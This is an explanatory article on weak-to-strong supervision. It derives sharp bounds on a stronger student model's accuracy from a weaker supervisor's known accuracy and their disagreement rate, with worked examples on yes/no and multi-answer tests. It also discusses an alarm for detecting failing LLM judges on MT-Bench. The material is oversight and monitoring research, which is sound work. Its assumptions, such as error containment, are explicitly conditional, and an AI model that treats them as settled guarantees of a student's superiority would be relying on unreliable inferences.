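# How far a supervisor's accuracy and its disagreement with a student bound the student's accuracy

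## The student, the supervisor and what can be observed without true answers

In weak-to-strong supervision, a more capable AI model, the student, learns from the answers of a less capable one, the supervisor. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect to face later, when people will have to train and check systems that are better than they are at the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for anyone to understand. In the experiments, the weak model represents the people, and the strong model represents the system they would have to oversee.

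Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the set-up at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small language model, the supervisor, which means they trained it further on a particular task, using questions with true answers. The supervisor then answered a fresh set of questions, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those answers (its "labels"), mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the large model on true answers, which gave them a ceiling for comparison. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a supervisor of about GPT-2's ability typically closed half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the finding counterintuitive. The student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, yet it ends up more accurate than they are.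 Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a large model already has much of the ability the task requires, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to perform.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student is only as good as its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a set of questions about which of two chat replies is better. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise.

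All of these scores depend on true answers. Wen and colleagues kept the true labels from the agents, but a remote server held them and used them for grading. Burns and colleagues also used true answers to evaluate their experiments, and they note that there will be none for tasks people cannot evaluate. They warn that the small models standing in for human supervisors may make different mistakes from people, and that a future student may find human mistakes easier to imitate. So even a well-measured pattern of student errors in the laboratory may not carry over to students supervised by people.

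### Why nobody can simply grade the student

If the supervisor is the best available source of answers, one could still use its labels as the answer key. The supervisor would then score 100% by construction, so no student could score higher, and every disagreement would count as a student error, even when the student is right.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that researchers routinely treat human labels as the truth when they test classifiers, which assumes that humans are more accurate than the classifiers. They distinguish a model's agreement with human labels, which can be counted, from its unobserved accuracy against the true answers, and they find that many benchmarks do not separate the two.

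Three quantities matter here, each of them a share of the same set of questions:

- Supervisor accuracy, *a*, is the share on which the supervisor's answer is true.
- Student accuracy, *s*, is the share on which the student's answer is true.
- The disagreement rate, *d*, is the share on which the two give different answers.

The unknown is the student's accuracy, *s*. Counting the student's disagreement with the supervisor, *d*, requires no true answers. The supervisor's accuracy, *a*, has to come from another source, perhaps an audit that predates the student or a long record of judgments whose outcomes eventually became known. If the audited questions and their answers were still available, one could test the student on them too, and much of the difficulty would go away. The case of interest is the one where only the value of *a* survives. Using that value also assumes that the supervisor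 is as accurate on the present questions as it was on the old ones.

### The table of outcomes

Assume that each question has exactly one true answer. Then every question falls into one of five classes.

| Outcome | Supervisor | Student | Same answer? | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | yes | *a* − *u* |
| Lost item | right | wrong | no | *u* |
| Corrected item | wrong | right | no | *v* |
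| Shared error | wrong | wrong | yes | 1 − *a* − *v* − *w* |
| Split error | wrong | wrong | no | *w* |

The entries in the last column follow from the definition of *a*. The supervisor is right on the questions both get right and on the lost items, so the "both right" share is *a* − *u*. The supervisor's mistakes, 1 − *a*, consist of corrected items, shared errors and split errors, so the share of shared errors is 1 − *a* − *v* − *w*.

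Now count the questions the student gets right. They are the ones both get right, plus the corrected items:

*s* = *a* − *u* + *v*

Then count the disagreements. They are the lost items, the corrected items and the split errors:

*d* = *u* + *v* + *w*

Everything that follows depends on these two identities. They hold for any student and any supervisor, whatever the reason for their errors, because they only add up classes of questions. The difficulty is that lost items and corrected items enter *d* with the same sign and *s* with opposite signs, so a count of disagreements combines the two quantities we most want to separate.

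Split errors need at least three possible answers. If the only answers are yes and no, a student and supervisor who are both wrong have given the same answer, so *w* is zero. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into two-answer questions, so split errors cannot occur there. They can occur in the chess puzzles the researchers also used, where the answer is a move.

Engineers who replace an old model with a new one already count some of these classes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a lost item a negative flip and a corrected item a positive flip, with the old model as the supervisor. They trained the same image classifier twice and got error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, yet on 6.44% of the images the second network was wrong and the first was right. By the identity for *s*, the second network must also have corrected the first on 6.39% of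 the images.

The identity for *d* applies to another pair of networks that Yan and colleagues compared. Each network was right on 78.3% of images, and the two differed on 10.4%. Because their accuracies are equal, *u* and *v* are equal, and Yan and colleagues put each at 5.2%. If the 10.4% includes every image to which the networks gave different labels, 5.2% is an upper limit for each, since some of the differences may be split errors.

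Newer language models also get some questions wrong that older ones got right. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) give the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth, with "blue whale" as the keyed answer. Qwen2.5 got it right, but the newer Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". To calculate the negative flip rate, Sheng and Lu divide by the number of questions the old model got right, whereas Yan and colleagues divide by the total number of questions. Multiplying Sheng and Lu's rate by *a* gives *u*.

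### A thousand yes/no questions

The running example is a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. The supervisor is right on 700 of them, and the student disagrees with it on 200. So *a* = 0.7, *d* = 0.2 and *w* = 0. Here are two ways to fill in the table.

| Outcome | If all disagreements are losses | If all disagreements are corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | 700 |
| Lost items | 200 | 0 |
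| Corrected items | 0 | 200 |
| Shared errors | 300 | 100 |
| **Supervisor right** | **700** | **700** |
| **Disagreements** | **200** | **200** |
| **Student right** | **500** | **900** |

A student that answers 500 of the 1,000 yes/no questions correctly does no better than random guessing, while one that answers 900 correctly makes a third as many errors as its supervisor. The supervisor's accuracy and the number of disagreements are the same in both columns, so an observer who has only those two figures cannot tell which column describes the real student. A longer test would not help, because a million questions could divide in the same proportions.

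Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for tasks with numerical answers, using mean squared error instead of accuracy. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, so no amount of data without true answers can distinguish them. In one world, a particular supervisor's student has a mean squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's; in the other, it is 1 higher. Any rule for guessing without true answers whether the student's error is lower or higher than the supervisor's will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

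Their observer, unlike the one in the running example, doesn't know how accurate the supervisor is. The supervisor's error is 3.25 in one of their two worlds and 11.25 in the other, so knowing it would be enough to tell the worlds apart. In the example with a thousand questions, the ambiguity remains even though the observer knows the supervisor's accuracy.

### What "identified" and "sharp" mean

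Economists have long worked with data that narrow down a quantity without determining it, and they call their method partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the procedure. One first asks which values could have produced the observed data, using as few assumptions as possible. Then one adds assumptions, one or several at a time, and reports how each shrinks the set of possible values. The aim is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions, not to reach a single value, though one may remain at the end.

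The values of the student's accuracy *s* that fit the observed numbers and the stated assumptions form an interval, called the identified interval. An opinion poll's margin of error comes from asking a limited number of people and narrows as the pollster asks more, but the identified interval keeps its width even if *a* and *d* are known exactly.

Bounds on *s* are sharp if nobody can narrow them without new data or new assumptions. To prove that bounds are sharp, one has to show that *s* cannot fall outside them and produce a possible world for every value between them. In the running example, "between 300 and 950 right" is true of the student but not sharp, because the range includes values that no filling of the table can produce. Molinari calls such a range an outer region.

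In the running example that is easy to do. Start from the student who is right on 500 and turn one lost item into a corrected item. The number of disagreements stays at 200, the supervisor stays at 700, and the student gains two right answers, one on the question it no longer loses and one on the question it now corrects. Repeat this and the student passes through 502, 504 and so on up to 900, which in fact are the limits of what the two numbers allow. (The odd totals are missing only because questions come in whole numbers. For shares of a large population the gaps close.)

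Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, apply the same method to language models that answer yes/no questions whose true answers are hidden. They try to estimate the share of questions whose true answer is yes, and find that the models' answers alone allow any value from 0 to 1, however many models are asked. The bounds become informative only with outside knowledge of the models' reliability. For the student, that outside knowledge is the supervisor's accuracy, *a*. Without it, a disagreement rate of 0.2 would be compatible with a student who is right on everything and a supervisor who scores 0.8, or with a student who is right on nothing and a supervisor who scores 0.2.

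### Accuracy, superiority and agreement

Three questions about a student are easily confused: how accurate it is, whether it is more accurate than its supervisor, and how closely it matches the supervisor's labels. Only the last, which is 1 − *d*, can be computed without the true answers. Four students of the same 700-question supervisor show how much the three answers can differ.

| Student | Matches the supervisor on | Right on | Beats the supervisor? |
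|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 1,000 | 700 | no, it ties |
| Only corrects, 200 times | 800 | 900 | yes |
| Only loses, 200 times | 800 | 500 | no |
| Makes no errors | 700 | 1,000 | yes |

The flawless student has the worst match in the table because it differs from the supervisor on all 300 of the supervisor's errors. A developer who picked students by how well they reproduce the labels would rank it last and the copier first. But a poor match doesn't show that a student is accurate, since the student who only loses items also matches poorly.

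In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) considers what an observer can infer from agreement between experts without an answer key or any expert's accuracy. If two experts disagree, they cannot both be perfect. If they agree on everything, the observer learns nothing about their accuracy, since both may be right or both wrong. But if the supervisor's accuracy *a* is known, complete agreement means that the student's accuracy is also *a*.

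Whether the student beats its supervisor is a narrower question than how accurate the student is. By the identity for *s*, the student is ahead exactly when it corrects more items than it loses, and split errors don't affect this. An observer can therefore sometimes know that the student is ahead while still being quite unsure of *s*. If some assumption limited *s* to values from 0.72 to 0.9 in the running example, the student would be better than its supervisor at every one of them. From here on, to certify a student means to show that *s* exceeds *a* in every world that fits the data and the stated assumptions. The two numbers do not certify the student in the running example, because they also fit a student who is right on only 500 questions.

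## The range of student accuracies when nothing is assumed about the errors

Suppose we know the supervisor's accuracy *a* and the disagreement rate *d*, but assume nothing about where the student goes wrong. The student may copy the supervisor's mistakes, correct them, or fail on questions that the supervisor answers correctly. The two identities from the previous section still hold, and none of the five shares in the table of outcomes can be negative. Together, these constraints give an interval for *s*. Further assumptions can only remove values from this interval, so it contains every interval that later sections derive.

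People who test classifiers met this problem long before there were language models to supervise. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) derived upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when a human labeller's error rate is known and the classifier's errors may be related to the labeller's. Few others have studied it. Su (2024), reviewing work on faulty labels in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, lists four earlier works on testing with such labels and considerably more on training with them.

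### Two possible answers

Yes/no questions have no split errors, so every disagreement is either a lost item or a corrected item, and *u* = *d* − *v*. Putting this into the identity for *s* gives

*s* = *a* − *d* + 2*v*

Only *v*, the share of corrected items, is still unknown. It counts twice because the number of disagreements is fixed, so each extra corrected item also means one fewer lost item.

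The student cannot correct more questions than it disagrees on, and it cannot correct more than the supervisor gets wrong. So *v* is at most *d* and at most 1 − *a*. It is also at least zero, and sometimes it has to be larger. If there are more disagreements than questions the supervisor gets right, the surplus must fall on questions the supervisor gets wrong. Anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer to a yes/no question is right, so the surplus, *d* − *a*, consists of corrected items. Together:

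max(0, *d* − *a*) ≤ *v* ≤ min(*d*, 1 − *a*)

These limits are a case of the Fréchet inequalities, which bound how often two events can coincide given only how often each one happens. Here the events are "the supervisor is wrong" and "the supervisor and the student disagree".

With the smallest possible *v*, the student's accuracy is *a* − *d* if *d* is at most *a*, and *d* − *a* otherwise. With the largest possible *v*, it is *a* + *d* or 2 − *a* − *d*, whichever is smaller. Absolute values make the result shorter:

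|*a* − *d*| ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − |1 − *a* − *d*|

For the test of 1,000 questions, with *a* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9. These endpoints correspond to the 500 and 900 right answers in the two columns of the earlier table.

Suppose instead that the supervisor is right on 900 of the 1,000 questions and the student disagrees with it on 300. The supervisor is wrong on only 100 questions, so at most 100 of the disagreements are corrections and at least 200 are losses. In the best case, the student is right on 900 − 200 + 100 = 800 questions. In the worst case, all 300 disagreements are losses and the student is right on 600. So *s* lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the student is certainly less accurate than its supervisor.

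The width of the interval is twice the smallest of the four numbers *a*, 1 − *a*, *d* and 1 − *d*. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the interval is at most 0.1 wide for any *d*. The interval is widest when *a* and *d* are both 0.5. Then *s* can be anything from 0 to 1, even though *a* and *d* are known exactly.

A student has to disagree with its supervisor often to be much more accurate, because its accuracy is at most *a* + *d*, the upper end of the range. For example, a student that matches a supervisor with accuracy 0.7 on 95% of questions is right on at most 75% of them.

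### A world for every value in the interval

To prove that the bounds are sharp, we fix all of the supervisor's and student's answers and treat the answer key as the unknown. For any target value of *s* in the interval, we choose a key that divides the questions as follows.

| Class | Share of questions | Not negative as long as |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | (*a* + *s* − *d*)/2 | *s* ≥ *d* − *a* |
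| Lost items | (*a* + *d* − *s*)/2 | *s* ≤ *a* + *d* |
| Corrected items | (*s* + *d* − *a*)/2 | *s* ≥ *a* − *d* |
| Shared errors | 1 − (*a* + *s* + *d*)/2 | *s* ≤ 2 − *a* − *d* |

The key fits the answer sheets because the lost and corrected items add up to *d* and the other two classes add up to 1 − *d*. Where the supervisor and student agree, the key matches their common answer in the required proportion of items, and where they disagree, it matches one of their two answers. The supervisor is right on the "both right" and lost items, which add up to *a*, and the student is right on the "both right" and corrected items, which add up to *s*.

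The conditions in the last column are the four limits of the interval. Every value of *s* in the interval satisfies all four, and some answer key gives the student that accuracy. If *s* is outside the interval, at least one condition fails and some class of questions would need a negative share. In the running example, the key for a student who is right on 760 questions makes both parties right on 630 and gives 70 lost items, 130 corrected items and 170 shared errors.

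### Three or more possible answers

A third possible answer allows split errors, but these don't change the upper end of the interval. Each one uses up a disagreement and one of the supervisor's mistakes without giving the student a right answer, so the student's best case has none of them.

At the lower end, split errors matter only if *d* is larger than *a*. As long as *d* is at most *a*, the worst case is that every disagreement is a loss, which leaves *a* − *d* as before. Once *d* exceeds *a*, some disagreements must fall on questions the supervisor gets wrong. On a yes/no test the student would be right on those. On a test with more answers it can be wrong in its own way, and its accuracy can drop to zero:

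max(0, *a* − *d*) ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − |1 − *a* − *d*|

These bounds are sharp too. Any weighted average of the worst-case and best-case outcome tables still has non-negative shares, a supervisor accuracy of *a* and a disagreement rate of *d*, and changing the weights moves *s* from one bound to the other. Each such table has a key, because on every disagreement the key can pick an answer that neither party gave.

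Suppose a supervisor is right on 400 of 1,000 questions and the student disagrees with it on 700. If the questions are yes/no, the student is right on at least 300. If they have four possible answers, the student could be wrong on all 1,000. It would miss the 400 that the supervisor gets right, and on the other 600 it would give the supervisor's wrong answer to 300 and a different wrong answer to 300. In both cases, the student is right on at most 900.

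In both earlier examples *d* is smaller than *a*, so their intervals are the same for any number of possible answers. The only difference is that split errors make odd totals possible, which can't occur here on a yes/no test. If one of 200 corrected items becomes a split error, the student is right on 899 questions instead of 900.

### Showing that a student is worse, and showing that it is better

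The student is certainly worse than its supervisor when the upper end of the interval lies below *a*. The limit *a* + *d* can never do that, so 2 − *a* − *d* must be less than *a*, which means

*d* > 2(1 − *a*)

The student can correct at most 1 − *a* of the questions, the share the supervisor gets wrong. If it disagrees with the supervisor on more than 2(1 − *a*) of the questions, it must be less accurate than the supervisor, however the mistakes are arranged. This threshold is 0.6 for a supervisor who is right 70% of the time, 0.2 at 90%, and 0.02 at 99%. If the supervisor is right on half of the questions or fewer, no disagreement rate guarantees that the student is less accurate.

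To certify the student, the lower end of the interval has to be above *a*. With three or more possible answers this cannot happen, because the lower end is either zero or *a* − *d*. With two, it happens when *d* − *a* is greater than *a*:

*d* > 2*a*

Since *d* is at most 1, this requires a supervisor who is right less than half of the time on yes/no questions.

| *a* | *d* | *s*, two answers | *s*, three or more answers | Compared with the supervisor |
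|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | better or worse |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | better or worse |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | worse |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | better or worse |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 1 | better if there are two answers, otherwise open |

Even the last row's certificate that the student beats the supervisor is worth little. If we know that a yes/no supervisor is right only 30% of the time, we can reverse all its answers to get one that is right 70% of the time. The student disagrees with this reversed supervisor on 30% of the questions. The student's accuracy is still between 40% and 100%, so it is no longer certain to beat the reversed supervisor.

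The asymmetry arises because, as long as *d* is at most *a*, one possible answer key makes the supervisor right on every disagreement. Under that key, the student has corrected none of the supervisor's errors. Even a flawless student therefore cannot be shown to be accurate from these two numbers alone. If the supervisor's accuracy is 0.7, a flawless student must disagree with it on 300 of 1,000 questions, which only places the student's accuracy between 0.4 and 1.

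The supervisor's accuracy and its disagreement with the student are often not enough to identify a bad student either. A student that flips a coin on each yes/no question disagrees with any supervisor about half of the time. With *a* = 0.7, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, as in the second row of the table, so we can't conclude that the student is worse than the supervisor. We can conclude this only if the supervisor is right more than 75% of the time.

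Disagreement above 2(1 − *a*) would show that the student is less accurate than its supervisor, but students in weak-to-strong experiments tend to disagree much less than that. Burns and colleagues found that students given plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels consistently agreed with the supervisor at a high rate, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In those cases *d* is smaller than 1 − *a*. If the supervisor is also right more than half of the time, the student's accuracy can lie anywhere from *a* − *d* to *a* + *d*. This range is centered on the supervisor's accuracy, so *a* and *d* alone don't show whether the student has improved on its supervisor.

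Burns and colleagues concluded from the high agreement that the students were imitating some of their supervisors' errors, and this follows from *a* and *d* alone. The supervisor gets a fraction 1 − *a* of the questions wrong and the student disagrees with it on a fraction *d*, so the student must repeat the supervisor's error on at least 1 − *a* − *d* of all questions, which is 100 questions in the running example. Burns and colleagues also found that agreement falls as the gap between student and supervisor grows. The interval *a* ± *d* is therefore wider for the students furthest ahead in ability, which are the ones the research is mainly about.

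### When the supervisor's accuracy is uncertain

As the previous section showed, the disagreement rate places no limit on *s* without a value for *a*, but it does limit the two accuracies jointly. The four conditions in the table of shares are symmetric in *a* and *s*, and they imply that the two accuracies differ by at most *d* and add up to at most 2 − *d*. With *d* = 0.2, the student's and supervisor's accuracies are within 0.2 of each other, and at least one of them is no higher than 90%. Both could still be high or both low, and finding out which requires outside knowledge of one of them.

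Chen and colleagues found that language models' answers alone put no limit on the share of true yeses. To prove this, suppose the models' answers follow the same pattern whether the truth is yes or no. The answers then contain no information about the truth, so any share of true yeses from 0 to 1 fits what the observer sees. Assuming that the models say yes at least as often when the truth is yes as when it is no doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. More data doesn't help either, because a 95% confidence interval that is valid in all these cases must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

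Chen and colleagues narrow the range with outside knowledge from calibration, which means error rates measured on questions with true answers. In their example, experts had judged 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them as toxic. It caught 79.5% of the responses the experts had judged toxic and cleared 87.1% of the others. Treating these two rates as minimums puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. The experts had judged 65% of the responses toxic. Allowing for sampling error in the two rates widened the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

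Calibrated error rates of this kind have an advantage over the supervisor's accuracy *a* because the models' answers can contradict them. If no toxic share is compatible with both the rates and the answers, the observer learns that the rates no longer apply. The disagreement rate *d* can never contradict *a* in this way, because every pair of values between 0 and 1 is possible. So *d* alone cannot show that *a* is outdated, even if the supervisor has become less accurate since the audit or the new questions are harder.

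Often an observer will have a range for *a* rather than a single value, if only because the audit covered a limited number of questions. The interval for *s* is then the union of the intervals for each possible *a*. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) handles approximately known error rates of medical tests this way. Suppose *a* is between 0.65 and 0.75 and *d* is 0.2. The lowest possible *s* is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, and the highest is 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95. The uncertainty of 0.1 in *a* has widened the interval from 0.4, its width when *a* was exactly 0.7, to 0.5.

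The observer has to use the same value of *a* for the supervisor's accuracy and for the bounds on the student's. A student with an accuracy of 0.72 is more accurate than a supervisor at 0.7 but less accurate than one at 0.75. A lower limit on *a* is enough to show that the student is worse. For example, if the supervisor is right on at least 90% of questions, any disagreement rate above 0.2 shows that the student is less accurate.

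The answer key used to audit the supervisor may itself contain errors, in which case the audited *a* measures the supervisor's agreement with the key, not its correctness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about automated judges whose error rates are calibrated by treating fallible human labels as the truth. The interval in this section can still bound the supervisor's true accuracy if the key takes the supervisor's role and the supervisor takes the student's. Suppose the key is right on 98% of questions and the supervisor matches it on 70%. They disagree on 30%, so the supervisor's true accuracy lies between 0.68 and 0.72. If the student then disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of questions, *s* lies between 0.48 and 0.92.

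This requires knowing the auditors' accuracy, which someone also has to measure. Obradović discusses the same regress in medicine, where each reference test seems to need another to check it. Doctors can sometimes end the regress with a different kind of evidence, such as autopsies, a patient's response to treatment, or biopsies that are too invasive for routine use. For an AI supervisor, the equivalent would be questions whose answers eventually become clear without anyone's judgment.

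### What the answers themselves add

Someone with both answer sheets can see more than the disagreement rate. In the running example, the sheets might show that the supervisor answered yes to 700 questions and no to 300, and that the student disagreed with 50 of the yes answers and 150 of the no answers.

If the observer has only the sheets and the supervisor's overall accuracy, these details do not narrow the interval. The proof of sharpness kept every answer on both sheets fixed, and there was still a key for every value of *s* between 0.5 and 0.9.

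The details become useful if the audit recorded the supervisor's accuracy separately for each true answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on every question whose true answer is yes and on half of those whose true answer is no. It said no 300 times. All 300 of those answers are correct and make up half of the true noes, so there are 600 true noes and 400 true yeses. The supervisor is right on 700 questions, as before, but the observer now knows that its 300 mistakes are all among its yes answers.

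The 150 questions on which the supervisor answered no and the student answered yes are therefore all lost items. On the other 50 disagreements, either the student or the supervisor could be right. The student is right on at least 500 questions and at most 700 − 150 + 50 = 600, so it is less accurate than its supervisor. The upper limit was 900 when we used only the supervisor's overall accuracy.

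Obradović derived sharp bounds on the share of ill people a new medical test detects and the share of healthy people it clears, given the same two rates for an imperfect reference test. In one of his examples, both reference rates are 0.9 and the tests disagree on 10% of patients. The new test's rates can then be anywhere from 0.8 for both to 1 for both.

Knowing the supervisor's accuracy separately on true yeses and true noes can show that a student is more accurate than its supervisor, even when the supervisor is right more than half of the time. Suppose a supervisor recognises every true yes but only two thirds of the true noes, and says yes to 400 items and no to 600. Then there are 900 true noes and 100 true yeses, so 300 of the 400 yes answers are wrong and the overall accuracy is again 0.7. If a student changes 250 of the yes answers to no and leaves the rest alone, at most 100 of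 those changes are wrong and at least 150 are right. The student is therefore right on at least 700 − 100 + 150 = 750 items.

The same limitation applies here as for supervisors with accuracy below one half. An observer with this information can reverse each of the supervisor's yes-or-no answers and be right on 900 questions without using a student.

Separate accuracies for true yeses and true noes also make it possible to check the audit. A supervisor that recognises every true yes and half of the true noes says yes to the other half of the noes, so it must say yes to at least half of all questions. If it says yes to only 40% of them, the recorded rates cannot be right for this test.

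### Finite tests and an alarm

All the examples so far can be solved by hand, but problems with more labels, or with a separate requirement for each label, need a computer. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) formulates the problem as integer linear programming, in which the unknowns are whole numbers that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the number of questions with each true label and the number of times a grader gave each answer to those questions. For each true label, the grader's answers must add up to the number of questions with that label. A grader also cannot have given a label correctly more times than it gave that label in total.

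For a test of ten questions with labels *a* and *b*, Corrada-Emmanuel counts 286 combinations of the number of questions whose correct answer is *a*, the number of those the grader gets right, and the number of *b* questions it gets right. Suppose we then learn that the grader answered *a* four times and *b* six times. Between zero and four of its *a* answers are correct, and between zero and six of its *b* answers, which leaves 5 × 7 = 35 combinations. The grader's total score can still be anything from 0 to 10.

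The main use he proposes is an alarm for two or more graders, and it requires no knowledge of any grader's accuracy. The user sets a requirement, for example that each grader be right on more than half of the questions with each true label. A program checks every possible mix of true labels in the answer key. If no mix lets all the graders meet the requirement, at least one has failed it, and the alarm sounds. It gives no false alarms, provided the test has a correct answer key.

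Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge sees replies from two models, A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, disagreed on nine comparisons. There are 351 ways the answer key could divide the 25 questions among the three labels. He reports that the alarm sounds for any accuracy requirement above 46%.

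His published counts do not support that figure, because both graders do much better under the key in the last column of this table.

| Panel | GPT-4 | Comparisons | A possible key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie |
| A | B | 2 | A |
| tie | A | 1 | A |
| tie | B | 6 | B on five, tie on one |

This key has 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties. The panel gets 5 of the A's, 10 of the B's and all 4 ties right, and GPT-4 gets 4 of the A's, all 15 B's and 3 of the ties. Both graders are at least two-thirds accurate on every label, so the alarm cannot go off when the requirement is 50% or 60%.

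The correct threshold is two thirds. For both graders to exceed two thirds accuracy on every label, there could be at most 5 true A's, because GPT-4 answered A only four times. There could be at most 14 true B's, because the panel answered B only ten times, and at most 4 true ties, because GPT-4 declared only three. These limits allow at most 23 comparisons, but there are 25, so at least one grader doesn't exceed two thirds on some label.

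An alarm of this kind can miss real failures. Corrada-Emmanuel used a majority vote of human experts as the true answers. Seven of these answers were ties, and GPT-4 recognised one of them, far below a 50% requirement. Yet the graders' answers alone do not prove that any grader failed the requirement.

The alarm alone does not show which grader is at fault, but knowing the supervisor's accuracy can settle this. If two graders are each right on at least a share *t* of the questions, they disagree on at most 2(1 − *t*), so a higher disagreement rate means that at least one of them is below *t*. If *t* is set to the supervisor's accuracy *a*, the supervisor is not below *t*, so the student must be. This is the rule derived earlier for showing that a student is worse than the supervisor.

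In the MT-Bench example, the panel and GPT-4 disagreed on nine of the 25 comparisons, so they cannot both have scored 21 or more. If we also know that the panel was right on 14, GPT-4's score must be between 5 and 23. Its score was 15 according to the experts' vote.

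## Students that err only where the supervisor errs

Error containment is the assumption that the student gets right every question the supervisor gets right, so the share of lost items, *u*, is zero. On the questions the supervisor gets wrong, the student may repeat the mistake, make a different one, or answer correctly. People assume something like error containment when they expect a better model to know everything a weaker one knows, and more.

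For yes/no questions, containment fixes the student's accuracy. There are no lost items and no split errors, so every disagreement is a corrected item and *v* = *d*. The identity for *s* becomes

*s* = *a* + *d*

In the running example, all 200 disagreements are then corrections and the student is right on 900 questions. This is the upper end of the interval from 500 to 900, so containment selects the most favourable world that fits the two numbers. The student's lead over its supervisor equals the disagreement rate. (The misfit theorem, which a later section covers, links the two in a similar way for numerical answers, but starts from assumptions about training.)

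With three or more possible answers, a disagreement can also be a split error. The corrected items can then make up any share from zero to *d*, which gives

*a* ≤ *s* ≤ *a* + *d*

If the 1,000 questions had four possible answers each, the student would be right on between 700 and 900 of them. It cannot do worse than its supervisor, but it could tie by replacing 200 wrong answers with other wrong answers, so containment alone does not certify the student here.

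An observer can recover a single value by finding out how often two wrong answers coincide. The same-wrong rate, *m*, is the share of questions with the same wrong answer among those that both get wrong. Under containment the supervisor is wrong wherever the student is, so both are wrong on 1 − *s* of the questions, and the shared errors are *m*(1 − *s*). The shared errors are also what remains of the supervisor's mistakes after we remove the disagreements, 1 − *a* − *d*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *s* gives

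*s* = (*a* + *d* − 1 + *m*)/*m*

In the example, 100 shared errors remain. If *m* is 1, these are the student's only errors and it is right on 900 questions. If *m* is 0.5, they are half of its errors and it is right on 800. If *m* is one third, as we would expect if the student and supervisor each picked at random among three wrong options, the student is right on 700 and has gained nothing. The student's accuracy therefore depends heavily on *m*. A later section gives measured values of *m*.

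### Refuting containment

Under containment, the student disagrees with the supervisor only where the supervisor is wrong, so *d* is at most 1 − *a*. If *d* is larger, containment is false, and the student is wrong where the supervisor is right on at least *d* − (1 − *a*) of all questions. In the earlier example, the supervisor is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and the student disagrees on 300, so the student is wrong on at least 200 questions that the supervisor gets right.

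Containment can fail even when the disagreement rate is below this limit. If the student and supervisor disagree on any question, some answer key that fits both answer sheets makes the supervisor right and the student wrong on at least one such question. Containment is certain only for a student that copies every answer, and such a student corrects none of the supervisor's errors.

A student can also easily pass this test without satisfying containment. If a supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and a student gets 150 of those wrong but corrects 100 of the supervisor's errors, they disagree on 250 questions, which is below the limit of 300. Under containment, the student would have 950 right answers, but it has 650. Each question the student loses makes the estimate two too high, because the observer counts the loss as a gain. Burns and colleagues found that students in weak-to-strong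 experiments often disagree with their supervisors less than the supervisors err, so the test will rarely detect students that violate containment.

Knowing more about the supervisor makes the test stricter. In an earlier example, the supervisor's "no" answers were all correct and the student changed 150 of them to "yes". Those 150 are lost items, so containment fails even though the student disagreed on only 200 questions overall. A known same-wrong rate *m* also sets a minimum number of disagreements. If *m* is 0.5 and the supervisor makes 300 mistakes, even a student that corrects none of them would give a different wrong answer to 150. With fewer than 150 disagreements, either containment fails or the value of *m* is wrong.

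### Allowing some lost items

Strict containment fails if the student loses a single item, so a more realistic assumption is that *u* is at most some small number ε. For yes/no questions, *s* = *a* + *d* − 2*u*. As long as *d* is no larger than 1 − *a*, and ε is no larger than *a* or *d*, the sharp bounds are

*a* + *d* − 2ε ≤ *s* ≤ *a* + *d*

The lower end is above *a* only if ε is below *d*/2. With 200 disagreements, the break-even point is 100 lost items. An observer can therefore certify that the student is more accurate than the supervisor if they can show that fewer than 100 items were lost. Ruling out more than 100 losses is not enough, because exactly 100 would leave the two equally accurate.

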